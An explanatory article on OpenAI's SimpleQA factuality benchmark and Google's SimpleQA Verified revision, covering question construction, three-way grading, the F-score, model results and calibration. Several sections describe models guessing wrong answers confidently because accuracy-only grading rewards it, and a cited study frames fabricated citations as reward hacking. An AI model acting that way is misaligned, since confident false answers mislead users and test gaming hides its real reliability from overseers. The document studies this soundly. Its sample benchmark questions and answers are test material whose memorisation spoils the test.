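# SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified: measuring whether language models get short facts right

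## How OpenAI built SimpleQA and what it first showed, October 2024

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, each with a reference answer. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released it on 30 October 2024 as a benchmark: a fixed test that anyone can run on a language model to see how often the model gets facts right, how often it gets them wrong, and how often it declines to answer. A typical question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. (The answer is Michio Sugeno.)

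SimpleQA addresses hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce fluent statements that are false or unsupported by evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) distinguished closed-domain hallucinations, such as a detail in a summary that is missing from the original article, from open-domain ones, which are false claims about the world with no source text to check them against. SimpleQA covers only open-domain hallucination and tests only parametric knowledge, meaning what a model can recall from its trained weights without search or other tools. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Google's later revision of the test, distinguished this kind of recall from two other abilities that researchers measure, sticking to a provided document and using a search engine.

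A long reply can contain dozens of factual claims, and checking an arbitrary claim is hard. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, OpenAI's paper on the test, by allowing only short questions with a single answer. The drawback was that nobody knew whether accuracy on short answers carries over to long ones.

OpenAI wanted a harder test than the existing short-question ones. The two best known were TriviaQA (2017), built from trivia questions, and Natural Questions (2019), built from real Google searches. By 2024 both were saturated, meaning that good models scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), human graders had already scored the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing Chat at about 80% on Natural Questions and 86% on TriviaQA.

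### Writing and checking the questions

OpenAI hired people, whom it calls AI trainers, to browse the web and write questions with answers. Each question had to have one indisputable answer, so it had to specify the kind of answer required. For example, a question about where the Obamas met had to ask "which city" or "which company". The answer also could not change over time. A question about a character's partner in *Grey's Anatomy* therefore had to name the season, but trainers could not just add "as of 2023" to a question. Each answer needed a supporting web page, and the answer had to be available by 31 December 2023 so that models with training data up to that date could be compared fairly.

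The question also had to be hard for OpenAI's own models. While writing it, the trainer saw replies from four of them and marked each one correct, incorrect or not attempted. If none was incorrect, the trainer had to discard the question and write another. A question that three models answered correctly could still get in if the fourth got it wrong. For most of the work, all four models were GPT-4 versions with different release dates. Towards the end, OpenAI replaced one with the weaker GPT-3.5, which let in slightly easier questions and made the test somewhat useful for small models. OpenAI's website announcement, *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), says instead that most questions had to make GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate.

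Keeping questions because particular models failed them is called adversarial selection, and it matters a good deal for reading the scores.

A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer. OpenAI dropped the question if the two answers did not match, or if the second trainer thought the answer was disputable or might change. It also required the two trainers' sources, two to four pages in total, to come from at least two different websites. ChatGPT flagged questions that broke the rules and tidied the grammar.

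As a last check, a third trainer answered a random 1,000 of the finished questions and matched the reference answer 94.4% of the time. Wei and colleagues reviewed the 56 mismatches by hand. In 15, the automatic grader had rejected a correct answer; in 7, the trainer had answered incompletely; and in 6, the trainer had contradicted the source they cited. The other 28 questions, or 2.8% of the sample, were flawed. Some were ambiguous, for example because they didn't specify driving or flying distance between two cities. For others, reputable sources disagreed or more than one answer was correct. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, for instance, was shown at the Pacific National Exhibition in two different years. From these results, Wei and colleagues estimated the benchmark's error rate at about 3%.

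That estimate is best read as a minimum. It assumes that the grader never accepted a wrong answer, and it counts only mistakes that a third person searching the web would dispute. If all three people trusted the same mistaken page, the error would be missed. This is a real possibility because Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions, compared with 410 for the fan encyclopedia site Fandom. Google's researchers later corrected or removed some faulty labels.

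In the finished set, 32.8% of the answers are dates, 24.1% are people, 15.3% are numbers, 9.9% are places, and 18.0% are something else. Science and technology is the largest topic with 858 questions, followed by politics with 709 and art with 550. Much of the set covers obscure facts, such as the exact day the Carrie Underwood album *Cry Pretty* went gold.

### Three grades

Each reply gets one of three grades. Wei and colleagues illustrate them with a question about which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst.

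A reply is graded correct if it contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it, so it is still correct if it names Weghorst and adds the minutes of his goals. A reply is graded incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, even if it hedges. "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and so is a reply that names Weghorst but tentatively adds that van Dijk scored too. A reply is graded not attempted if it leaves out some or all of the answer without contradicting it, as in "I don't know" or a suggestion to search online. Declining in this way is also called abstention.

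The grades don't depend on how confident an answer sounds. A wrong name counts equally against a model whether it comes with warnings or is stated flatly, although a reader would take the two differently. A correct answer with "but I'm not sure" attached gets full credit.

The grader is a version of ChatGPT that receives the question, the reference answer, the reply and a page of instructions with examples. Researchers call a language model used this way an autorater. The older method, checking whether the reply matched a stored string of text, often marked modern models' correct replies wrong. On Natural Questions, the best system in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* scored 80.3% with human graders and 61.8% with string matching. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) traced most such failures to differences in wording, and found that a prompted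 model was a reasonable substitute for human graders on short answers. OpenAI did not formally study its own grader, but Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with two of the grades.

### The F-score and its reward for guessing

Two percentages summarize the grades. Accuracy (the paper's "overall correct") is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly. Correct given attempted is the share of its attempted answers that were correct. A model can raise the second by attempting only what it is sure of, usually at some cost to the first. OpenAI combined them into one number, the F-score, which is their harmonic mean. If c is the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect ones and n the number not attempted, the formula simplifies to

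F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n).

The F-score gives some credit for declining to answer. A model that attempts every question and gets 30% right has an F-score of 30%. A model that correctly answers 80% of the questions it attempts reaches the same F-score with correct answers to only about 19% of all questions.

It also rewards guessing, as the computer scientist Adam Kalai pointed out to OpenAI before publication. Wei and colleagues proved that a model with a better than 50% chance of being right always gains by answering, whatever its other results. The formula implies something stronger. Take a question that the model would otherwise leave unanswered, and suppose that its best guess has probability q of being right. Answering lowers n by one and raises either c or i by one, so the denominator grows by exactly one whether the guess is right or wrong. The numerator grows by two if the guess is right,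 which makes an expected gain of 2q. The expected score is then (2c + 2q) / (2c + 2i + n + 1), and a line of algebra shows that it beats the old score whenever

q > c / (2c + 2i + n) = F / 2.

So the break-even point is half the model's current F-score. At an F-score of 40%, a guess raises the expected score if it has more than a 20% chance of being right. Since F cannot exceed 100%, the break-even point cannot exceed 50%, the threshold in the paper's proof. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) had derived the same rule for programs that sort items into categories. If the program's probabilities are accurate, the best cut-off is half the best achievable F-score.

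A drawback of the F-score is that it gives worse models more incentive to guess. A model with an F-score of 8% can expect to raise its score with any guess that has more than a 4% chance of being right.

Wei and colleagues offered an alternative score without this loophole. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses p points, where whoever runs the test chooses p. A guess now raises the expected score only if q is greater than p / (1 + p), which is 50% at p = 1 and 90% at p = 9. This threshold no longer depends on how good the model is. The score's weakness is that the choice of p is somewhat arbitrary, as Wei and colleagues admitted.

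Models may not be able to act on such a penalty even when they know about it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kalai and colleagues told four frontier models how confident they had to be before answering. The models abstained more as the required confidence rose, but at 75% and 90% (equivalent to p = 3 and p = 9), all four still scored worse than they would have by declining every question. The paper's own tests, on openly published models, suggest that abstention can depend heavily on the prompt's wording. With the required confidence at 75%, an instruction to reply with either an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% barely changed the rate.

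### The first results

OpenAI tested four of its own models and four from its competitor Anthropic. GPT-4o was OpenAI's main chat model at the time, and o1-preview was its first "reasoning" model, which writes out a long chain of thought before replying. GPT-4o-mini and o1-mini were smaller versions. The Anthropic models were Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from smallest to largest, and the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI ran its models without web browsing. All figures below are percentages except those in the last column, which gives the penalty score per 100 questions, calculated from the published grades with p = 1.

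| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Correct given attempted | F-score | Score at p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | 47.0 | 44.8 | −5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 38.6 | 38.4 | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 44.5 | 35.0 | −7.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5 | 36.9 | 39.6 | 38.8 | 29.3 | −13.4 |
| o1-mini | 8.1 | 63.4 | 28.5 | 11.3 | 9.4 | −55.3 |
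| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7 | 19.3 | 75.0 | 22.9 | 9.2 | −13.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6 | 90.5 | 0.9 | 8.7 | 8.6 | −81.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 19.6 | 75.3 | 20.6 | 8.2 | −14.5 |

(Wei and colleagues print 38.0 for GPT-4o's correct given attempted, but 38.2 correct out of 99.0 attempted is 38.6.)

By December 2026 every model in the table was more than two years old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The finding that the ranking depends on which score is used has lasted better.

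GPT-4o beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on F-score, 38.4 to 35.0. It gave 9.3 more correct answers per hundred questions but also 24.7 more wrong ones, because it attempted nearly every question while Claude declined about a third. With one point deducted per wrong answer, GPT-4o scores −22.6 and Claude −7.2. Claude comes out ahead once the penalty exceeds about 0.38 points. Claude therefore did better on these questions if a wrong answer is considered even half as bad as a correct one is good.

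Claude could also have raised its F-score by guessing. If it had answered all the questions it declined and got one in five of them right, its F-score would have risen from 35.0 to 35.9, but its share of wrong answers would have risen from 36.1% to 64.1%. Lower in the table, GPT-4o-mini was wrong on nine questions in ten and still outranked Claude 3 Haiku, which was wrong on one in five.

Every number in the last column is negative, so at p = 1 a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher than all eight models. At p = 9, Claude 3 Sonnet would have scored highest of the eight, though it got 5.7% of the questions right. A heavy penalty favours models that rarely answer, and for many uses these are no better than models that guess.

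The reasoning models declined to answer more often. o1-mini answered about as many questions correctly as GPT-4o-mini (8.1% against 8.6%) but left 28.5% unattempted, against 0.9%, so its share of wrong answers was 27 points lower. OpenAI suggested that such models may use their extra reasoning to recognize when they do not know an answer. The F-score barely reflects the lower error rate, at 9.4 for o1-mini and 8.6 for GPT-4o-mini.

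That improvement called for caution. OpenAI (2024) had already used SimpleQA in September, in its safety report for the o1 models, where it reported a "hallucination rate" of 0.61 for GPT-4o and 0.44 for o1-preview. These figures are consistent with the share of all questions that each model answered wrongly. The report also mentioned anecdotal feedback that the o1 models hallucinated more than GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and it named chemistry as a field that the tests did not cover. This feedback is weak evidence, but a result on short trivia questions gives little reason to dismiss it.

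### Why the scores were so low

Some news outlets treated the figures as general error rates. Futurism wrote that even the best new models were far more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. On this test, o1-preview answered 48.1% of questions incorrectly and 42.7% correctly, a smaller gap than Futurism's wording suggests, and the test consisted of questions that OpenAI's models had already made mistakes on. The Decoder (2024), a news site that covers AI, made a similar error and corrected it on 1 November, explaining that the low scores reflected especially difficult questions rather than how well the models handle factual questions in general.

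Nobody has published scores on the questions the trainers threw away, so there is no direct measure of how much of SimpleQA's difficulty comes from adversarial selection. The closest evidence is in *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), whose team wrote more than 100 obscure factual questions in the style of SimpleQA but did not filter them against models. Four versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek got between 68% and 75% right. The report attributes the easier questions to the missing filter, but the models and question writers also differed, so the gap from SimpleQA scores is only a rough indication of the filter's effect.

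OpenAI worried that it might have made a test that was hard only for GPT-4o. Wei and colleagues were reassured that the Claude models also scored low. That is reasonable, but the way questions are selected can still bias a comparison between models. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 18 different models to remove the easy items from four language-understanding tests. Scores fell for nearly all models, on one test from a typical 80–90% to no more than 45%, and models built on the same base as the filtering model did disproportionately badly. If something similar happened with SimpleQA, the table understates GPT-4o's performance relative to Claude's.

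Phang and colleagues also found that filtering kept too many items on which human annotators disagreed. That could happen in SimpleQA when the trainer's own answer is mistaken, because a model that answers correctly is then marked wrong and the question passes the difficulty check. The second trainer was meant to catch such cases and presumably caught most of them.

### Do the models know when they are wrong?

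To abstain at the right moments, a model needs some sense of how likely it is to be right. Calibration measures this. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are correct. Wei and colleagues tested calibration in two ways.

In one experiment, OpenAI asked each of its models for its best guess and a confidence between 0% and 100%, sorted the answers into 15 bands by confidence, and compared the stated confidence in each band with the accuracy. Accuracy rose with stated confidence but fell well short of it for all the models. The larger models were better calibrated than the smaller ones, with o1-preview ahead of o1-mini and GPT-4o ahead of GPT-4o-mini.

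The other experiment measured a model's confidence by how often it repeated an answer. The researchers asked the same question 100 times, with the randomness in the model's output switched on, and took the most frequent answer. If that answer appeared 60 times, the model's confidence was taken to be 60%. Accuracy rose with frequency for every model, and larger models again did better. For o1-preview, accuracy roughly matched frequency. That suggests the frequency of the model's answers was a better guide to its reliability than the confidence figures it stated.

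The researchers grouped the 100 answers by matching text, so two phrasings of the same answer counted as different answers. This lowers the measured frequency, which may have made overconfident models look better calibrated than they were.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, repeated the exercise on SimpleQA with five newer commercial models. They drew 50 answers per question and grouped them by meaning. The models were far more consistent than accurate. Claude Opus 4.6 gave its most frequent answer about 84% of the time on average, but that answer was right on only 48% of the questions. For four of the five models, stated confidence was an even worse guide to accuracy than consistency was. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was about 52 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.4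 and 20 for Claude Opus 4.6, the one model whose stated confidence was a better guide than its consistency.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 private questions. It found that calibration generally improved with model size and more reasoning, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

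## Larger models, reasoning models and the reward for guessing, 2025

OpenAI and Google both reported SimpleQA scores when they launched new models in 2025. The table below lists scores without web browsing, from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The OpenAI figures after GPT-4o come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5*, *o3 and o4-mini System Card* and *GPT-5 System Card* (all 2025). A system card is the report on safety tests that a developer publishes with a model. The Gemini figures come from Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) and, for the June version, from Google DeepMind's product page.

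OpenAI reported a "hallucination rate" alongside accuracy. On SimpleQA, this is the share of all questions that the model answered incorrectly, so subtracting both figures from 100 gives the share it did not attempt. Google reported only accuracy. All figures are percentages, and the last column may be off by a point because of rounding.

| Model | Date | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
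| GPT-4o | October 2024 | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 |
| o1 | February 2025 | 47 | 44 | 9 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 62.5 | 37.1 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 52.9 | – | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 49 | 51 | 0 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 20 | 79 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | May 2025 | 50.8 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 54.0 | – | – |
| gpt-5-thinking | August 2025 | 55 | 40 | 5 |
| gpt-5-main | August 2025 | 46 | 47 | 7 |
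| gpt-5-thinking-mini | August 2025 | 22 | 26 | 52 |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | August 2025 | 11 | 31 | 58 |

GPT-5 is a family of models. gpt-5-main answers quickly, gpt-5-thinking reasons before it replies, and the mini and nano models are smaller versions of gpt-5-thinking.

Gaps of a few points in this table mean little, because OpenAI's own figures for a single model differ by that much. o1 scores 47% here but 42.6% in *simple-evals*, OpenAI's public collection of test code and results. In the August 2025 card, o3 scores 54% instead of April's 49%, o4-mini scores 24% instead of 20%, and GPT-4o scores 44%. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures come from the latest versions of live models, which may explain some of the differences. gpt-5-thinking appears six points more accurate than o3 when compared with o3's April score, but only one point more accurate when compared with its August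 score, which is the fairer comparison.

### Accuracy rose with model size

GPT-4.5, which was not a reasoning model, had the highest accuracy in the table. OpenAI described it as its largest chat model yet and credited its broader knowledge to more computing power and data in training, along with other technical improvements. o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 87.3% on a 2024 mathematics competition at its high reasoning setting, against 36.7% for GPT-4.5. On SimpleQA, however, o3-mini got 15% and GPT-4.5 got 62.5%.

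The same pattern appears within product families. In OpenAI's results, GPT-4.1 scored 41.6%, its mini version 16.8% and its nano version 7.6%. With reasoning switched on, Google DeepMind reported 13.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 26.9% for Flash and 54.0% for Pro, from cheapest to most expensive.

Reasoning itself added little. With it switched off, Flash-Lite scored 2.3 points lower on SimpleQA and Flash 1.1 points lower, although both models dropped more than 10 points on a mathematics test. OpenAI ran o3 at low, medium and high reasoning effort and got 49.4%, 49.4% and 48.6%. This is roughly what one would expect from a test of parametric knowledge, since a model can't work out the day an album went gold the way it can work out the answer to a mathematics problem.

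Neither company discloses how many parameters these models have, so "size" here means a model's place in a product range and, for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's description of it. Larger models may also have had more or better training data. The newer gpt-5-thinking scored about seven points below GPT-4.5, so newer models are not always more accurate.

Size also explains accuracy much better than it explains errors. o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini are both small models that answer a little over a fifth of the questions correctly. In the August card, o4-mini gets 75% wrong and gpt-5-thinking-mini gets 26% wrong, because gpt-5-thinking-mini declines to answer about half the questions and o4-mini declines almost none.

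### What changed between o1 and o3

OpenAI's April 2025 card became known for a different result, that o3 hallucinated twice as often as o1 (33% versus 16%). That result came from PersonQA, an internal OpenAI test of publicly available facts about people, not from SimpleQA. The card reports both tests side by side. The last column below again gives the remainder, assuming that PersonQA's hallucination rate is also a share of all questions.

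| Test and model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, o1 | 47 | 44 | 9 |
| SimpleQA, o3 | 49 | 51 | 0 |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 20 | 79 | 1 |
| PersonQA, o1 | 47 | 16 | 37 |
| PersonQA, o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 16 |

On SimpleQA, o3's error rate was 7 points higher than o1's, a relative increase of about 16%. OpenAI called this effect minor. It explained the results on both tests by saying that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", and so makes more correct claims as well as more incorrect ones. OpenAI expected o4-mini to do badly on PersonQA because smaller models know less about the world.

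The numbers fit that description. For every 100 PersonQA questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1 and got 12 more right and 17 more wrong. Results on SimpleQA hardly changed, perhaps because o1 had left only 9% of its questions unanswered, compared with 37% on PersonQA, so o3 had little room to attempt more.

But saying that o3 made "more claims" does not explain why it had become more likely to answer. OpenAI acknowledged that "more research is needed to understand the cause of these results."

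Whether o3 was worse than o1 on PersonQA depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. o3 has the higher F-score, about 61 to 58, but if each wrong answer loses one point, o1 scores higher, 31 to 26. The size of the increase in hallucination rate is also uncertain, because o1's reported rate has varied. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* gives o1 a rate of 20% at the time of the GPT-4.5 launch, which would make o3's 33% an increase of about two thirds.

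### Why pretraining produces false facts

In September 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech proposed a general explanation for this sort of guessing in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that pretraining makes some false statements statistically unavoidable and that the usual way of grading models then rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty. A version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*, a title that covers only the argument about grading.

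Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to reproduce the patterns of a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues start from an easier task, which is sorting statements into true and false. Any language model can do this sorting. Let E be the number of plausible false statements, and count a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Then test the sorter on a mixture that is half true statements and half random false ones. If V is the number of valid statements, the paper proves that

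rate of false output ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − V/E − δ.

The term V/E is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones. A birthday, for example, has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones. The term δ measures a form of miscalibration: the gap between how often the model produces statements whose probability it puts above the 1/E cut-off and how often those statements occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

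So a model that can't tell true statements from false ones will also produce false ones. For spelling, the sorting error is close to zero, and the formula implies almost nothing. For the birthdays of people missing from the training text, the sorter does little better than a coin toss, so its error rate is near one half and the formula puts the rate of false output near 100%.

This holds even if the training text contains no mistakes, because the errors depend on how often the text states each fact. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Their reasoning goes back to an estimator by Alan Turing, which uses the facts that appear only once in a sample to estimate how many others the sample has missed. Similarly, a birdwatcher who keeps seeing species for the first time can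 infer that many remain unseen.

The exact theorem subtracts a few corrections from the 20%. The largest is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. This is about 12 points with a million examples, more than half of the bound, but half a point with a billion.

The theorem doesn't give a minimum error rate for SimpleQA. OpenAI required sources from at least two websites for each SimpleQA question, so most of these facts probably appear more than once in the text that models learn from. The theorem also applies to pretrained models, while SimpleQA tests finished products that have had further training. Kalai and colleagues state that a finished product need not hallucinate at all. For example, a program could answer questions using a database and a calculator, and reply "I don't know" to everything else.

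### Why grading rewards guessing

The further training, called post-training, ought to teach a model to decline when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues think it falls short because developers tune their models to do well on tests, and most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), its blog post about the paper, gives the example of a model asked for a birthday it doesn't know. Guessing "September 10" has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, while answering "I don't know" always earns zero.

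Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined graded answers only as right or wrong. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model marks replies on a scale from 1 to 10. They thought its marking instructions might still lead the model to give "I don't know" a lower mark than a fair reply containing a hallucination.

SimpleQA was not among the ten, and its three grades were meant to avoid this problem, but people often used it as a right-or-wrong test. For SimpleQA, Google's tables and OpenAI's *simple-evals* both report only accuracy, so guessing less can lower a model's score but can't raise it.

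The blog post demonstrates this with SimpleQA results for two small OpenAI models. The last four rows below follow from the first three.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Incorrect | 75% | 26% |
| Not attempted | 1% | 52% |
| Correct given attempted | 24% | 46% |
| F-score | 24 | 30 |
| Score per 100 questions, 1 point off per error | −51 | −4 |
| Score per 100 questions, 3 points off per error | −201 | −56 |

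On accuracy, o4-mini is slightly ahead, but the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini does better on every other score. Per 100 questions, it gives 2 fewer correct answers and 49 fewer wrong ones, so it is the better model for anyone who thinks an error does at least a twentieth as much harm as a correct answer does good. Both models would still have done better on the penalty scores by declining every question.

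The comparison is good evidence that a model's accuracy doesn't show how often it answers wrongly. It is weaker evidence that accuracy-based grading caused o4-mini to guess, because the two models differ in many ways that OpenAI has not described. OpenAI says it trained the GPT-5 models to hallucinate less when they rely on their own knowledge. If so, the behaviour changed along with the training goal, which fits the paper's argument. But the change was much smaller in the large models, and gpt-5-thinking declined only 5% of the questions. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that one GPT-5 model got slightly worse, from 49% wrong in its August version to 52% in its October version.

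### Telling the model the threshold

Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state how confident a model should be before it answers. With a threshold of t, the model should answer only if it is more than t confident, and it loses t/(1 − t) points for an error. At t = 0.75, for example, it loses 3 points. (The paper gives 2 points for this example, which must be a slip.) At t = 0 there is no penalty for errors, as in ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

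This is the penalty score from the original SimpleQA paper, with the penalty set so that a guess raises the expected score only if its chance of being right exceeds the threshold t. The difference is that the tester now tells the model the threshold. If the penalty is secret, a cautious model scores best under some penalties and a model that guesses more scores best under others, so developers can keep disagreeing about which penalty is fair. When the threshold is stated, a single model can do best at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers. Kalai and colleagues call this ability behavioral calibration. A tester can check for it by comparing a model's accuracy and error rate across thresholds, without asking the model to state a probability.

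They also want these rules in the tests that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's software fixes work. They think another specialized hallucination test would change little while the main leaderboards kept rewarding guesses.

Kalai and colleagues concede that three grades are still crude. The scheme treats trivial and serious errors alike, and it has no category for a vague but true answer. It also handles long replies badly, because a biography with one mistake gets the same grade as one with ten.

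### Objections

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that language models don't guess, because guessing implies that the model could have held back, and a language model only ever computes the next token (a word or piece of a word). On this view, rewards can change the style of a model's output but can't stop it from generating.

That is an accurate description of the mechanism, but a model can still abstain, because "I don't know" is also a string of tokens and training can make it more likely. A stronger objection is that a model might learn to produce the phrase regardless of what it knows. The SimpleQA comparison is evidence against this. If gpt-5-thinking-mini knew about as much as o4-mini and had declined 52% of the questions at random, it would have answered roughly 12% of all the questions correctly. It answered 22% correctly, so it must have declined mostly where it would have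 been wrong.

A more serious gap is the lack of causal evidence. Kalai and colleagues name two causes of hallucination, a model's inability to recall a fact and its incentive to answer anyway, but *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that they don't separate the two by experiment. That paper, which presents its work as a complement to theirs, compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but an honest reply differs between them.

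*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides direct evidence that rewards can change how often a model abstains. Models received some reward during training for saying "I don't know". A moderate reward cut wrong answers substantially without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This supports the claim that training incentives matter, but it doesn't show that public leaderboards lead developers to train models to guess, which is the claim the proposed reform depends on.

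The poor scores of the four frontier models in the later experiment by Kalai and colleagues suggest that stating the threshold may also do little for models not trained to use it.

In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, university researcher Wei Xing argues that companies selling chatbots have little commercial reason to adopt OpenAI's solution. Xing says that users want confident answers to any question, and that a model needs extra computation to judge whether it is certain enough to reply.

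OpenAI, however, says in its blog post that being calibrated needs much less computation than being accurate. The SimpleQA evidence is less encouraging, because OpenAI's more reliable measure of o1-preview's confidence, how often it repeated an answer, required 100 replies per question.

As for users' patience, Vempala said in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the threshold for answering could change with the context, so a chatbot could guess freely in a pub quiz but hold back on a drug dose. SimpleQA also exaggerates how often a cautious model would decline to answer. gpt-5-thinking-mini left 52% of the questions unanswered, but OpenAI had chosen those questions because its earlier models got them wrong.

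## SimpleQA Verified: how Google corrected the test, and scores up to late 2026

In September 2025, Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research published SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions with a corrected answer key. They kept OpenAI's three grades and its F-score but changed the questions and the grader's instructions.

Google found wrong and ambiguous reference answers in SimpleQA, and many repetitive questions. For example, 119 questions, or 2.7% of the test, ask for the founding date of a Colombian municipality. Another eight ask about the codes of regional transport offices in India, and seven ask for the season and episode of a *South Park* scene. A single gap in a model's knowledge could therefore lower its score by more than two points. The test was also skewed towards science and technology, and towards questions with dates as answers.

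Haas and colleagues suspected that individual trainers had written similar questions in batches because of how OpenAI rewarded the work. OpenAI's release doesn't identify who wrote which question, so outsiders can't check this.

### From 4,326 questions to 1,000

The table lists the steps in order, with the number of questions left after each one and Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score on those questions.

| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score |
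|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Use each source page only once | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove questions with similar meanings | 2,871 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions whose sources restrict AI crawlers | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance answer types and topics | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Check sources for non-numeric answers | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| Check sources for numeric answers | 1,073 | 56.5 |
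| Accept a range for numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Publishers can use a robots.txt file to keep AI companies from collecting their pages or training on them. In the crawler step, Haas and colleagues removed 809 questions whose listed sources belonged to publishers that restrict Google, OpenAI or Anthropic in this way. That is more than five times as many questions as the source checks removed, and the reason was unrelated to wrong labels. They noted that an obscure fact may appear on only a few websites. A model whose developer respects the restrictions might therefore never have seen the answer.

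Balancing reduced the share of answers that are dates or people. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test independently, puts dates at 22% of the answers and people at 20%, compared with 32.8% and 24.1% in SimpleQA. Politics is now the largest topic, at 18%. Established encyclopedias still dominate the sources, which Haas and colleagues took as a sign of credibility. Their dominance also means the test mostly covers facts a model could have learned from an encyclopedia.

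Google also made the test harder on purpose. At several steps, when choosing which of a group of questions to keep, it preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. At the end it dropped 73 questions that all three had answered correctly, to leave developers more room for improvement. The source checks and the numeric ranges had raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 54.0 to 58.4, and this last step lowered it to 55.6.

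Scores on the two tests are therefore similar partly by design. Across the 13 models that Google tested, the average F-score differed by only about a third of a point, though some models changed noticeably. GPT-4o dropped 3.5 points, Claude Opus 4 dropped 4.0 and Claude Sonnet 4 dropped 4.4, while o4-mini gained 2.9. GPT-4o was one of the three models used for selection, and another came from Anthropic, which also makes the two Claude models, so these drops look like the bias that Phang and colleagues found in filtered language tests. But the newer Gemini models hardly changed, even though the third selection model was Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the pattern is not consistent.

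### Grading numbers and hedged answers

To find weaknesses in OpenAI's autorater, Haas and colleagues had it grade each reply ten times with the randomness turned up, then read the replies whose grades varied most. Numbers were one common problem, because OpenAI's instructions required an answer to match the reference to the last significant figure. For example, one question asks how many people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the reference answer is 2,111,578. The autorater rejected 2,111,532, which is 46 fewer.

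Google's answer key now includes an accepted range for numeric answers, such as 2,006,000 to 2,217,157 for the Edinburgh Castle question. The width depends on the kind of number. Of 201 numeric answers that Google sorted, 89 still require an exact match, mostly because they are small counts. Another 84 allow about 1% either way, and 12 very large quantities allow about 5%. The remaining 16 were codes, identifiers or errors, for which a range makes no sense. The ranges alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score by 1.9 points.

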